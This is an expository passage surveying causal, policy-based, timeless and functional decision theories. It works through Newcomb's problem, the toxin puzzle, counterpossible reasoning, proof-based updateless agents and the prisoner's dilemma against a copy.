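
One-boxing is still better, but by $97,000 instead of $979,000. An agent that remembers its school gets different totals with the same $97,000 gap. For that agent, conditioning on the policy again gives the same result as surgery, because the policy provides no further evidence about the school.

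Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the general condition for two-boxing theories to do better. His graph has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, and background traits such as age and education influence both. Let Δ be the amount by which switching an agent from a two-boxing theory to a one-boxing theory raises the probability that the being predicts one-boxing. Two-boxing theories do better if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. Δ is 0.98 if the being scans everyone and 0.098 if it scans one agent in ten. If it scanned one in a thousand, Δ would be 0.00098, so an agent using policy surgery would take both boxes.

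### Circuitry and mapping

So far, Π could be either physical circuitry, like Salamon's innards in *Decision theory*, or a mapping from inputs to actions, which is what other work calls a policy. Such a mapping lists what the agent would do in each situation. Many circuits can implement the same mapping, just as many programs can sort the same list. The distinction makes no difference as long as the being cares only about what the circuitry would make the agent do.

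It matters if the being cares about the circuitry for its own sake. Suppose a being pays $1,000,000 to any agent whose circuits form a ring, whatever the agent does, and nothing to an agent whose circuits form a grid. It also briefly puts $1,000 on the table. An agent with ring circuits is too slow to pick the money up in time, but an agent with grid circuits can take it or leave it.

Suppose an agent has grid circuits but doesn't know its own layout. If Π is its circuitry, it calculates that ring circuits would be worth $1,000,000 and the best grid circuits only $1,000. It therefore "chooses" ring circuits and leaves the $1,000, as an agent with ring circuits would. Its circuits are still a grid, so it gets nothing. If Π is the mapping, the agent supposes only that it takes the money or leaves it. The probability that it has ring circuits is the same either way, so it takes the $1,000.

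The agent that chose its circuitry went wrong because deliberation does not determine how its circuits are laid out. An agent's conclusion that it will take one box helps make it an agent whose circuits produce one-boxing, but concluding that it would be good to be laid out as a ring does not change its layout. So the options for Π should differ only in what they make the agent do. The mapping must still be physically implemented, because otherwise the being would have nothing to scan and there would be no ordinary causal arrow from Π to P.

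"Policy intervention" also has a standard meaning in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and using that meaning would reverse the result here. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for replacing the rule that normally sets an action with a new rule, which may respond to what the agent observes. If the new rule always gives the same action, the replacement is ordinary surgery on that action. If we replace only the rule at A, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing is $1,000 better. One-boxing is better only if the graph also has an arrow from the rule to the prediction.

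### Mechanised graphs

MacDermott and colleagues put this arrow into a formal model called a mechanised causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value sets the probabilities of that variable given its other parents. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule, Π. The mechanism of the prediction is whatever the being uses to predict, and it depends on Π. The policy therefore influences the payoff along two paths, one through the act and one through the prediction's mechanism and then the prediction. The model no longer needs the separate "predisposition" that explained the correlation in the earlier graph.

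MacDermott and colleagues use the name "updateless causal decision theory" for surgery on the decision rule in a graph with ordinary physical arrows. The "updateless" part concerns agents that see something informative before they choose, which does not happen in the standard Newcomb problem. They also describe an experiment for learning the model, in which the experimenter randomly assigns decision rules instead of acts and this time lets the predictor examine the rules before predicting. If the predictor stays 99% accurate, the agents given the one-boxing rule would average $990,000 and the others $11,000. Both experiments are valid, but they measure the effects of different variables.

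The difference between them is partly one of timing. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pre-policy from post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents select their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens after the policies are fixed. For example, if a council announces a new speed camera, drivers form their habits with the camera in mind, but if the council hides it, they drive past with their old habits and get many more fines.

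In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the agent's act after the prediction changes the act but not the contents of the boxes, while intervening on its policy before the prediction changes both. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines an intervention on a decision rule as replacing the relation by which the agent would have selected that rule, and shows that this is a valid causal intervention. Intervening on a policy therefore doesn't require an unusual notion of causation. A two-boxer can still dispute whether an agent in front of the boxes should evaluate its options by an intervention that would have had to happen earlier.

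A program can carry out the calculation if someone gives it the right model. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a test on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may choose a probability r of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability r(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With the usual prizes, the expected payoff is:

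$1,000,000 × [r(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1,000 × (1 − r)

This is linear in r, so the best policy is to one-box or two-box with certainty, except at the accuracy where all policies are equally good. The slope is positive when α exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold that conditioning gives. The agents in the test consistently found the best policy for each level of accuracy. They had full information about the rewards and were designed to choose among policies, so the result confirms that the method can be programmed but is no evidence that it is the rational one.

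### Ranking acts by their policies

Barnett turns policy surgery into a theory of what to do in a single decision, called policy-based causal decision theory. Each value of the policy variable has the form "be the kind of agent that takes act a in this problem". Write πₐ for this value. The agent takes a with probability 1 if its policy is πₐ, and the value of the act is:

Value of a = Σ Pr(o | do(Π = πₐ)) × U(o)

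where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The theory still ranks acts, but it evaluates each act by the effects of being disposed to perform it. Two policies count as the same if they agree on the present problem, however much they differ elsewhere.

Barnett gives an example of what goes wrong if Π covers the agent's whole plan of life. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the agent could have preregistered for a $100 discount, but it doesn't remember whether it did. An agent choosing among whole plans would pick the best one, which was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. It would therefore sign up now, even if it had almost certainly not preregistered and was about to lose $50. On Barnett's version, the policies differ only in whether the agent signs up now. Signing up gains $50 if the agent preregistered and loses $50 if it didn't,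 so the agent signs up only if it is at least 50% sure that it preregistered, as it would under CDT.

Barnett expects critics to find this choice of policies ad hoc, and replies that being really uncertain about the earlier act amounts to treating it as independent of the policy. This is reasonable in the gym case, but it means someone must specify which past events depend on the policy before the theory can give any advice. For example, preregistration last year and a brain scan last Friday are both in the past, but the graph has an arrow from Π only to the scan.

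### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, had reached one-boxing by a similar route. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, and he still considers himself a causal decision theorist. He changed his mind because the usual excuse for why two-boxers end up poorer, that the predictor rewards irrationality, had begun to sound self-pitying to him.

He begins with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, it intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make it feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the reward depends only on the scan. By noon the agent has either earned the money or not, so it has no reason to drink. An agent that foresees this will find it hard to form the intention and collect the reward.

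Ordinary decision graphs have variables for the drinking, the scan, the reward and the sickness, but none for the intention. Spohn adds a decision node, which stands for the combination of beliefs, desires and intention that produces the act. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph because it includes the agent's own decision. If the agent decides only at noon, the decision node comes after the scan and the agent should not drink. If it decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The $10,000 is then well worth a few bad hours, so the agent decides to drink. The next day it drinks without reconsidering, because Spohn defines having decided to include not reconsidering.

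The reflexive graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape, with arrows from the decision node to A and P. Spohn contrasts it with an older graph by the philosopher Ellery Eells, in which an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision. In Eells's graph the decision has no effect on the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. Spohn and Eells agree that the correlation needs a common cause but disagree about whether the decision is that cause.

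Spohn must then reduce this larger graph to one in which the agent can compare acts. The agent knows what decision situation it is in, so it assigns probability 1 to the decision node's actual value. Spohn therefore removes the node and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction to preserve the dependence that the node created. The arrow points backwards in time, but it represents only the dependence due to the common cause he removed. On the reduced graph, surgery on A changes the probability of P, and one-boxing is worth $990,000 again. Spohn can therefore claim that he applies ordinary causal decision theory and corrects only the graph.

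Spohn does not allow such arrows for every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem the agent may still smoke, because the common cause is causally upstream of the decision. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he holds that a rational agent would not have the desire and would not smoke. This is plausible if the "desire" is an intention, which deliberation can change, but less plausible if it is a craving, which an agent cannot decide to drop.

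Barnett thinks the two theories are probably equivalent, though they may differ over observations made before the choice. Barnett's version is easier to use because its policies are simple statements about what the agent does, whereas the values of Spohn's decision node are entire decision models.

### When the policy is set

Both theories require the policy to exist before the prediction. Suppose the being scans the agent on Friday and the agent faces the boxes on Monday. If Π is the state of the agent's brain on Monday, the prediction is not one of its effects. The brain's state on Friday influences both the prediction and the state on Monday, and surgery on the Monday state cuts it off from the Friday state. The agent then gets the same values as under action surgery and takes both boxes. If Π is instead the state of its brain on Friday, just before the scan, the prediction depends on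 Π and the agent takes one box.

Barnett attributes a dispute with Soares and his co-author Benja Fallenstein to this kind of difference. In the disputed case, a researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will do $150 of damage to both himself and the agent unless the agent pays him $100, but he releases it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the agent has a chance to modify itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict whether the agent will take it.

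An agent that treats the researcher's decision as causally independent of its own choice assigns a fixed probability b to being blackmailed. It expects to lose b × $150 if it modifies itself, and b × $100 if it doesn't, because it would then pay the blackmailer. It therefore leaves itself as it is, and the researcher, who can foresee this, blackmails it. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a policy-based causal agent would make the same mistake, because the copy the researcher studies is causally separate from the agent. Barnett replies that Π should stand for the original source code, from which the copy came. A policy of paying then leads to blackmail and costs $100, while a policy of refusing prevents the blackmail.

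Moving Π earlier helps here, but moving it too early is as bad as leaving it too late. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world fixes what every agent will do, so if Π were that state, an agent would be choosing the history of the universe. Nozick's reluctant academic would make a smaller version of the same mistake if he counted his genes as part of his policy.

Barnett therefore places Π at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on a napkin. If a professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard and a student builds a machine that runs it, Π is the writing on the whiteboard. If the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", Π is the student's design, because the instruction does not implement any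 particular procedure. The beginning of the universe doesn't qualify either, since it determines the procedure without implementing it. (The location of Π also decides whether a copy of the agent lies downstream of it, which matters when the agent has to cooperate with the copy.)

The rule is less clear for brains. Barnett admits in a footnote that someone could count the smoking lesion as part of the smoker's policy, given how much it affects whether they smoke. An agent that drew the line there would treat the lesion as something it could choose not to have, and would give up smoking for no benefit. Barnett finds it intuitive that the lesion only influences the policy, but worries that the line is arbitrary in general. One could draw it by asking what the agent's deliberation could have changed, as with the ring and the grid. That gives the right answer for the lesion, but it relies on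 a notion of what deliberation controls, which is much of what two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about.

### Choosing a policy one already has

The main objection is that by Monday, the state of the agent's brain on Friday is as much a part of the past as the money in the boxes. Joyce accepts that a two-boxer may wish for the options a one-boxer has, but holds that the two-boxer doesn't have them. An agent warned before the scan would have good reason to turn itself into a one-boxer, and any causal decision theorist would tell it to, but this advice comes too late once the scan is over.

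Barnett replies that choosing acts already amounts to choosing a policy. A policy is only a collection of problem-act pairs, so an agent that is free to choose its act in each problem is free to choose the collection. This shows that an agent can settle which policy it has by acting, but not that it should count what the policy caused last Friday when deciding how to act. Barnett concedes that a defender of CDT could accept the point about freedom and still consider those effects irrelevant.

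Sjölander's analysis shows how someone could hold this position. He compares decision theories from the standpoint of a legislator who can influence how a population makes decisions, for example through education. If the predictor responds strongly enough to people's decision theories, the legislator should teach a theory that recommends one-boxing. A two-boxer can accept this calculation and still ask why someone already facing the boxes should reason like a legislator.

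Spohn replies that the agent had decided before the scan. It may not think about the boxes until Monday, but it then discovers that it was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered it. He admits that being committed without having reflected sounds strange and that this may be the weak part of his account. The account works best for an agent whose principles had already settled the question, and less well for one that was really undecided on Friday and whose scan could have come out either way.

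Joyce's own account of surgery as supposition may offer a better reply, because it lets an agent suppose a different policy as easily as a different act. If a robot runs a deterministic program, its act on Monday is as fixed as its code was on Friday. The two-boxer therefore can't reject policy surgery merely because the agent can't change its make-up, and has to rely on the difference between past and future. The one-boxer must then explain why this one past fact should vary when others stay fixed. The natural explanation is that the being examined the same procedure the agent is now using to decide.

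Barnett accepts that, on this explanation, no predictor can reward an agent for following a policy that the agent considers irrational, because a large enough reward makes the behaviour rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit described an apparent counterexample. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him so irrational that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is clearly sensible, but his behaviour under its influence seems irrational. Barnett replies that this behaviour is part of the best available policy and is therefore rational too. The man needs the drug only because the robber, unlike Newcomb's predictor, can't read his policy.

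Policy surgery still fails on some bets about the past. In Ahmed's bet about yesterday's state of the universe, an agent using action surgery raises its arm and takes a sure loss of $1. With policy surgery, if Π already existed yesterday, setting Π also changes yesterday's state, and the agent correctly expects to win $1 by keeping its arm down. But if the bet is instead about the state of the universe a million years ago, before anything implemented the agent's policy, that state is upstream of Π and surgery leaves its probability unchanged. Raising the arm then looks $9 better again, and the agent takes the sure loss.

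## Intervening on the algorithm's output

Policy surgery requires a physical thing that determines how the agent behaves and that existed early enough to influence the prediction. Timeless decision theory (TDT) does not, because the variable it sets is the result of a computation, and a result has no date or place. To argue for putting such a variable in a causal net, Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, first imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456.

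Suppose an engineer fully inspected both calculators before they left Earth, but never worked out the product herself. If she learns that the display on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the display on Venus shows 56,088 too. She can conclude this before light could travel between the planets.

This conflicts with a rule of causal nets. If neither of two variables causes the other, and we know the state of all their common causes and nothing about their common effects, the two must be independent. Two sealed copies of a letter, one on Venus and one on Mars, obey this rule. Someone who hasn't read the letter learns what the Venus copy says by opening the Mars copy, but someone who has read the original learns nothing new. The engineer's knowledge of both machines' physical state is like having read the original, yet she still learns about one display from the other.

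Her net must therefore be missing a variable that both displays depend on. The only relevant fact she doesn't know is what 123 × 456 equals, so Yudkowsky adds a node for that result, with an arrow to each display.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a numerical example of a similar case, in which calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987. A reliable source has told us that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and we give each a probability of 50%. In a net without the extra node, the displays are independent once we have inspected both machines. The probability that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so a ticket that pays $100 in that event is worth $25. But nobody who trusts the calculators would pay ten cents for it. With the extra node, each display depends on both the hardware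 and the product, and the probability of a mismatch falls to the small chance that a machine is faulty.

The node behaves like an ordinary unobserved cause in other ways too. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, we take the two that agree as evidence about the true product and infer that the third is wrong. The node represents our uncertainty about a result, so someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs wouldn't need it. This uncertainty follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the displays.

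### The timeless procedure

Yudkowsky extends the calculator example to choices by imagining an agent called Andy who runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the second box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the real Andy chooses. An observer who has inspected Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. is in the same position as the engineer if she can't work out what Andy will do but expects him and the copy to choose the same way.

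We can use this case, but not the predictor's track record, to determine whether the common cause of act and prediction is Π or L. If Andy's physical make-up were the only common cause, anyone who had fully inspected it would treat the act and the prediction as independent. The observer still expects them to match, so her net must also include L.

A TDT agent applies the same reasoning to itself. It adds to its net a node L for the output of one fully specified computation, that is, an algorithm together with its inputs. Arrows run from L to the agent's own act A, to the prediction P, and to the act of any other instance of the computation. The inputs must be included because an algorithm such as multiplication can give many results, and only a specific case such as 678 × 987 has a single one.

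The agent then conditions on the starting state of the computation, which includes its own code, beliefs and goals. After that, its choice gives it no further evidence about background causes, just as in the tickle defence a choice gives no further evidence once the agent has noticed a craving. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky concedes that the theory as he formulated it doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own goals. His 2010 paper includes a graph for a related case, in which the agent doesn't know which of two computations it runs.

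The agent then performs the surgery, setting L to each available act in turn and cutting the arrow that runs into L from the starting state. Without the cut, it could draw absurd conclusions from its own rationality, as the computer scientist Gary Drescher illustrated. Suppose the agent has already found that act 7 is worth 7, and now supposes that it takes act 6, which is worth 6. Because it knows that it always takes the best act, it falsely infers that act 6 is worth at least 7. The surgery blocks this inference, which runs backwards from the output to the reasons for it. The cut may also prevent an endless regress in which the agent has to predict its own output in order to compute it.

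Finally, the agent recomputes everything downstream of L, wherever the computation runs, and outputs the act with the highest expected payoff:

argmaxₐ Σ U(o) × Pr(this computation outputs a □→ o | rest of the universe)

Here "argmax" is the act a with the highest total, the sum is over the possible outcomes o, and the boxed arrow means "if surgery made this so, that would follow". In the shorter notation, the value of each act is E[U | do(L = a)]. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not give a complete formal algorithm, because he wanted to add steps that check whether an act still looks best once the agent expects to take it.

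Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed later, performs surgery on the same kind of node. Its formula is:

FDT(Pr, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[U | do(FDT(Pr, G, x) = a)]

Pr is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph, and x is what it has observed. On the left, FDT(Pr, G, x) is the act that comes out of the calculation. Inside the "do", the same expression is only the name of a node in the agent's model, the node L. This looks circular but isn't, because an agent can have a node for a value it doesn't yet know. The logician Stephen Kleene also showed how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself. (Because x is part of the node's name, an observation changes which node the agent sets. This matters only if the agent sees something informative before it chooses.)

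In Newcomb's problem, L replaces the Π of the policy calculation. Surgery deletes the factor Pr(L) and keeps the arrows from L to the act and the prediction. The agent's body carries out whatever the computation outputs, and the prediction matches the output 99% of the time. The values are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as under policy surgery, and the agent takes one box. The 99% accuracy requires a separate node for the prediction, because a predictor that makes mistakes isn't running Andy's exact computation. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from L to this node because a change in Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He admits that this reasoning is somewhat ad hoc.

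Since L has no date, surgery on it may also help with Ahmed's bet about the state of the universe a million years ago, where policy surgery led to a sure loss. The agent can hold that state fixed while letting what it guaranteed vary with L. If a physical state leads to a machine running a certain program, what else the state leads to depends on the program's output. An agent whose graph includes this dependence keeps its arm down and wins $1.

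### Is the answer built in?

Drescher wondered whether TDT assumes its own conclusion, since one-boxing follows immediately if we stipulate that changing one instance of a computation changes all the others. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky replies that we need this stipulation to model the calculators correctly. If we have inspected both programs and still expect them to agree, a causal net must include a common ancestor. He invites critics to produce a different graph that fits the same facts.

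This is a good answer to someone who rejects the node, but it is less effective against a two-boxer who accepts the node, uses it to predict that the second box is empty, and still intervenes on her act. Yudkowsky points out that anyone can use his diagrams for prediction without adopting his theory of choice, so he needs a further reason to intervene on L.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons involves Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and correctly forecast every player's winnings from their choices. When his own turn comes, Bob cuts his act off from the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can reply that he also uses the full graph to forecast his own winnings, and cuts the link only to compare his options. A TDT agent does much the same when it cuts L off from the starting state, which it wouldn't do to forecast someone else's choice.

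Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless agent can test its suppositions by trying them out. If it takes both boxes once out of curiosity, it will probably find $1,000, as it calculated. Bob, who expects to take both boxes, calculates that taking only one would leave him with almost nothing. But if he tries it, the predictor will probably have foreseen his choice, and he will find the million.

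Yudkowsky has the causal decision theorist reply that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to make Bob take one box, and that Bob would then find nothing. These two trials closely resemble the experiments that MacDermott and colleagues described, one of which assigns decision rules to agents and the other acts. Each trial confirms the theory whose intervention it copies, so neither can settle which intervention an agent should use to choose.

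### Subjunctive dependence

The relation between L and whatever varies with it need not be causal, so Yudkowsky and Soares call it subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. If the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently.

Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends both causally and subjunctively on the display, because she would write something different if the display were different. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green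 calculator.

The notion goes beyond causation. Suppose humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe have independently discovered arithmetic and built calculators, and both machines show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Both displays depend on the same sum, but no shared blueprint or earlier piece of source code could play the role of Π. A policy-based agent would therefore treat the machines as independent, whereas an FDT agent would let them vary together.

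CDT and FDT agents both compute a counterfactual by changing one thing and whatever depends on it, and holding the rest of the world fixed. A CDT agent changes its act and everything causally downstream of it, while an FDT agent changes the output of its decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the fact that it takes a particular action, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the type, which changes every token.

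FDT agents one-box and smoke, so FDT must also treat predictors differently from lesions. To show that the two differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments: one to take a single box, which takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. He would eagerly accept the first, because it causes the million to be there, and decline the second, because it does nothing for his survival. So a two-boxer has to agree that the problems differ in some relevant way. However, an ordinary causal arrow from the commitment to the prediction explains the difference, so the example supports policy surgery just as well as surgery on L.

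### Supposing a logical falsehood

The main difficulty with algorithm surgery is that a deterministic computation has only one possible output. If Andy's computation outputs "one box", the supposition that it outputs "both boxes" is false in every possible world, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

A false physical supposition is easier to handle because we can describe a sunny version of a cloudy Wednesday without contradicting ourselves. The mechanisms in the beach net are also separate, so we can replace the one that determines the weather and keep the one that determines how people respond.

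Arithmetic doesn't have separate mechanisms. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Then 6288 + 1049 might be 7338, or it might still be 7337, in which case adding one more would make no difference. Similarly, 7336 − 1048 might or might not still be 6288. Whichever facts we keep, the rules of addition eventually produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

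The best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals, by Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, doesn't help. Roughly, "if A were so, B would be so" is true on this account if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the sentence is automatically true whatever B is. Then, as with Goodman's butter, two conflicting counterfactuals are both true: if Andy's computation had output "both boxes", the second box would have been empty, and it would also have been full.

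Yudkowsky accepts that a timeless agent supposes an impossible world for every option it rejects. He distinguishes worlds the agent can see are impossible from worlds it doesn't yet know are impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false, and an agent that is still deliberating can reason about its own output in the same way. But if Bob supposes he takes one box while an exact simulation of him takes two, he can see the contradiction immediately, because he knows one computation produces both acts. Yudkowsky's rule is never to imagine the same computation giving different results on reliable machines.

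This distinction helps less once an agent has worked out what it will do. The calculation for Newcomb's problem takes two lines, and anyone who has followed it knows what a TDT agent outputs. Yudkowsky replies that the agent doesn't know its decision as a logical fact if it admits any possibility that further thought would change its answer. That may well be true of people, but a program that has proved what it will output can rule out that possibility, and it still needs a value for the option it won't take.

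Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.) An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change if its algorithm had a different output, rather than understand counterpossibles in general. People already manage this fairly well, since they often notice that someone is predicting them and consider what their choices imply for the prediction.

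The point about narrow questions is the strongest of these. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker, because a mathematician who assumes that the conjecture is false is assuming something that, for all she knows, might be true. If she reaches a contradiction, she learns that the assumption was wrong. An FDT agent that reaches a contradiction by assuming it chooses an option learns only that it won't choose that option. It needs a value for the option, so it has to stop reasoning before it reaches the contradiction.

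### Supposing a different decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant called FDT′ ("FDT prime"). An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with a different function, rather than if its own function had a different output. It works out how well it would do with each function on a list of candidates, then imitates the best one. This might seem to avoid logically impossible counterfactuals, since an agent could run a different program without contradiction.

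In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has predicted the output of d, the function the agent actually uses. Suppose the agent imagines running a one-boxing function f in place of d and changes nothing else. The prediction is still about d, so the probability p that the second box is full stays the same. A two-boxing function then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than f's, as under action surgery.

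To make the prediction change, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. But d doesn't behave like f, so the agent needs to know how a predictor would respond to a logical falsehood, a question FDT′ was meant to avoid.

The argument works against an agent that imagines the replacement happening now, after the prediction. If the agent instead imagines that its source code had been f all along, a predictor who read that code would have read f, and the supposition is logically possible. But this is policy surgery, with Π placed at the source code. It avoids counterpossibles only when the prediction is causally downstream of Π, so it doesn't help in cases like the human and alien calculators.

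### Attempts at a formal account

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examine two ways to formalize suppositions about an algorithm's output and briefly discuss a third. They focus on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent uses such suppositions to choose among whole policies. The same difficulties arise when the agent chooses a single act.

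One approach extends Pearl's graphs to include logical connections as well as causal ones. Given such a graph, the agent sets the node for its own algorithm to each option in turn, propagates the change, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. This method handles chance and gives definite values, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to build the graph. A detailed physical model of the world contains molecules and no nodes for algorithms. Even a reliable way to find every exact copy of the agent's algorithm wouldn't be enough, because the graph must also show how setting the node affects programs that only resemble the algorithm or imperfectly predict it.

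FDT also takes the graph as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true, so that one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They didn't know how to define it. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to infer other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone solves it, the formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing only because whoever described the decision problem drew an arrow from L to P. Without that arrow, the same formula favours two-boxing by $1,000.

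Graphs may also be the wrong tool for logic. Yudkowsky notes that in a causal chain from A through B and C to D, someone who knows A can still learn more about D by observing C. In a chain of implications, knowing that A is true is enough to deduce D, so learning C adds nothing.

The other approach that Soares and Fallenstein examine uses proofs instead of a graph. They treat the environment as a program that computes an outcome and the agent as a program that picks a policy. Their procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies and searches for a proof, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that the outcome results if the agent's algorithm picks that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof.

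In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the best outcome is $1,001,000, but there is no proof that either choice leads to it. The next best is $1,000,000. The predictor's calculation and the agent's choice have the same result, so there is a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and the procedure returns one-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein's own example is the blackmailer with the virus, who provably never releases it if the agent refuses to pay. The procedure doesn't need a specification of where the agent's algorithm appears in the environment, because any successful proof identifies those places.

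This method defines the best policy but can't be run, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs. It also needs certainty. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, neither choice provably leads to a particular outcome. The procedure then picks whichever policy comes first in alphabetical order, so it takes both boxes if the options are called "both boxes" and "one box".

A UDT agent's ability to predict others can even hurt it. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A human who knows that the other player can simulate him writes down 9. The UDT agent predicts this, so the best it can do is write down 1.

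A more basic problem is that these proofs use the classical "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Consider an algorithm that always picks Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. We can prove that this algorithm doesn't pick Medium, so we can also prove that if it picks Medium, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the best policy for this algorithm.

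The procedure doesn't make this mistake about the policy it chooses, a result that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. When it finds a proof about a policy, it picks that policy, so the "if" part is true. If the theory of arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the outcome in the proof then follows. But this guarantee covers only the chosen policy, and the proofs still give no sensible account of what would have happened under the others.

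To deal with chance, an agent could instead condition on the logical fact that its algorithm picks a given policy. It would need probabilities for logical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, and could then compute expected values as usual. But this could bring back the problems of EDT. If the agent is certain that it won't pick a policy, conditioning on picking it is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this idea as a possible evidential version of FDT, but say they have no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

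None of these attempts explains which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a deterministic algorithm outputs something else, or how that failure affects other algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that these questions are meaningful, or that any satisfactory method of answering them exists. Soares later co-wrote the paper that calls the difficulty technical, but it leaves the same questions open.

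## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In Newcomb's problem, surgery on Π and surgery on L give the same values because the prediction is downstream of both. They can differ when the agent faces another agent that runs the same computation but has no physical connection to it. The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. A comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses these payoffs to the agent, which cares only about its own total:

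| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 6 | 1 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, and 5 more if the other player cooperates, whatever the agent does. Let Δ be the probability that the other player cooperates supposing the agent cooperates, minus the same probability supposing the agent defects. The methods differ only in the value they give Δ. The expected payoff of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 5Δ − 1, so the agent should cooperate if Δ is more than 0.2.

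Under action surgery, Δ is always zero because the other player's move is not downstream of A. If the other player cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 5c and defecting is worth 5c + 1, so the agent defects. Two such agents get 1 each, whereas they would get 5 each if both cooperated.

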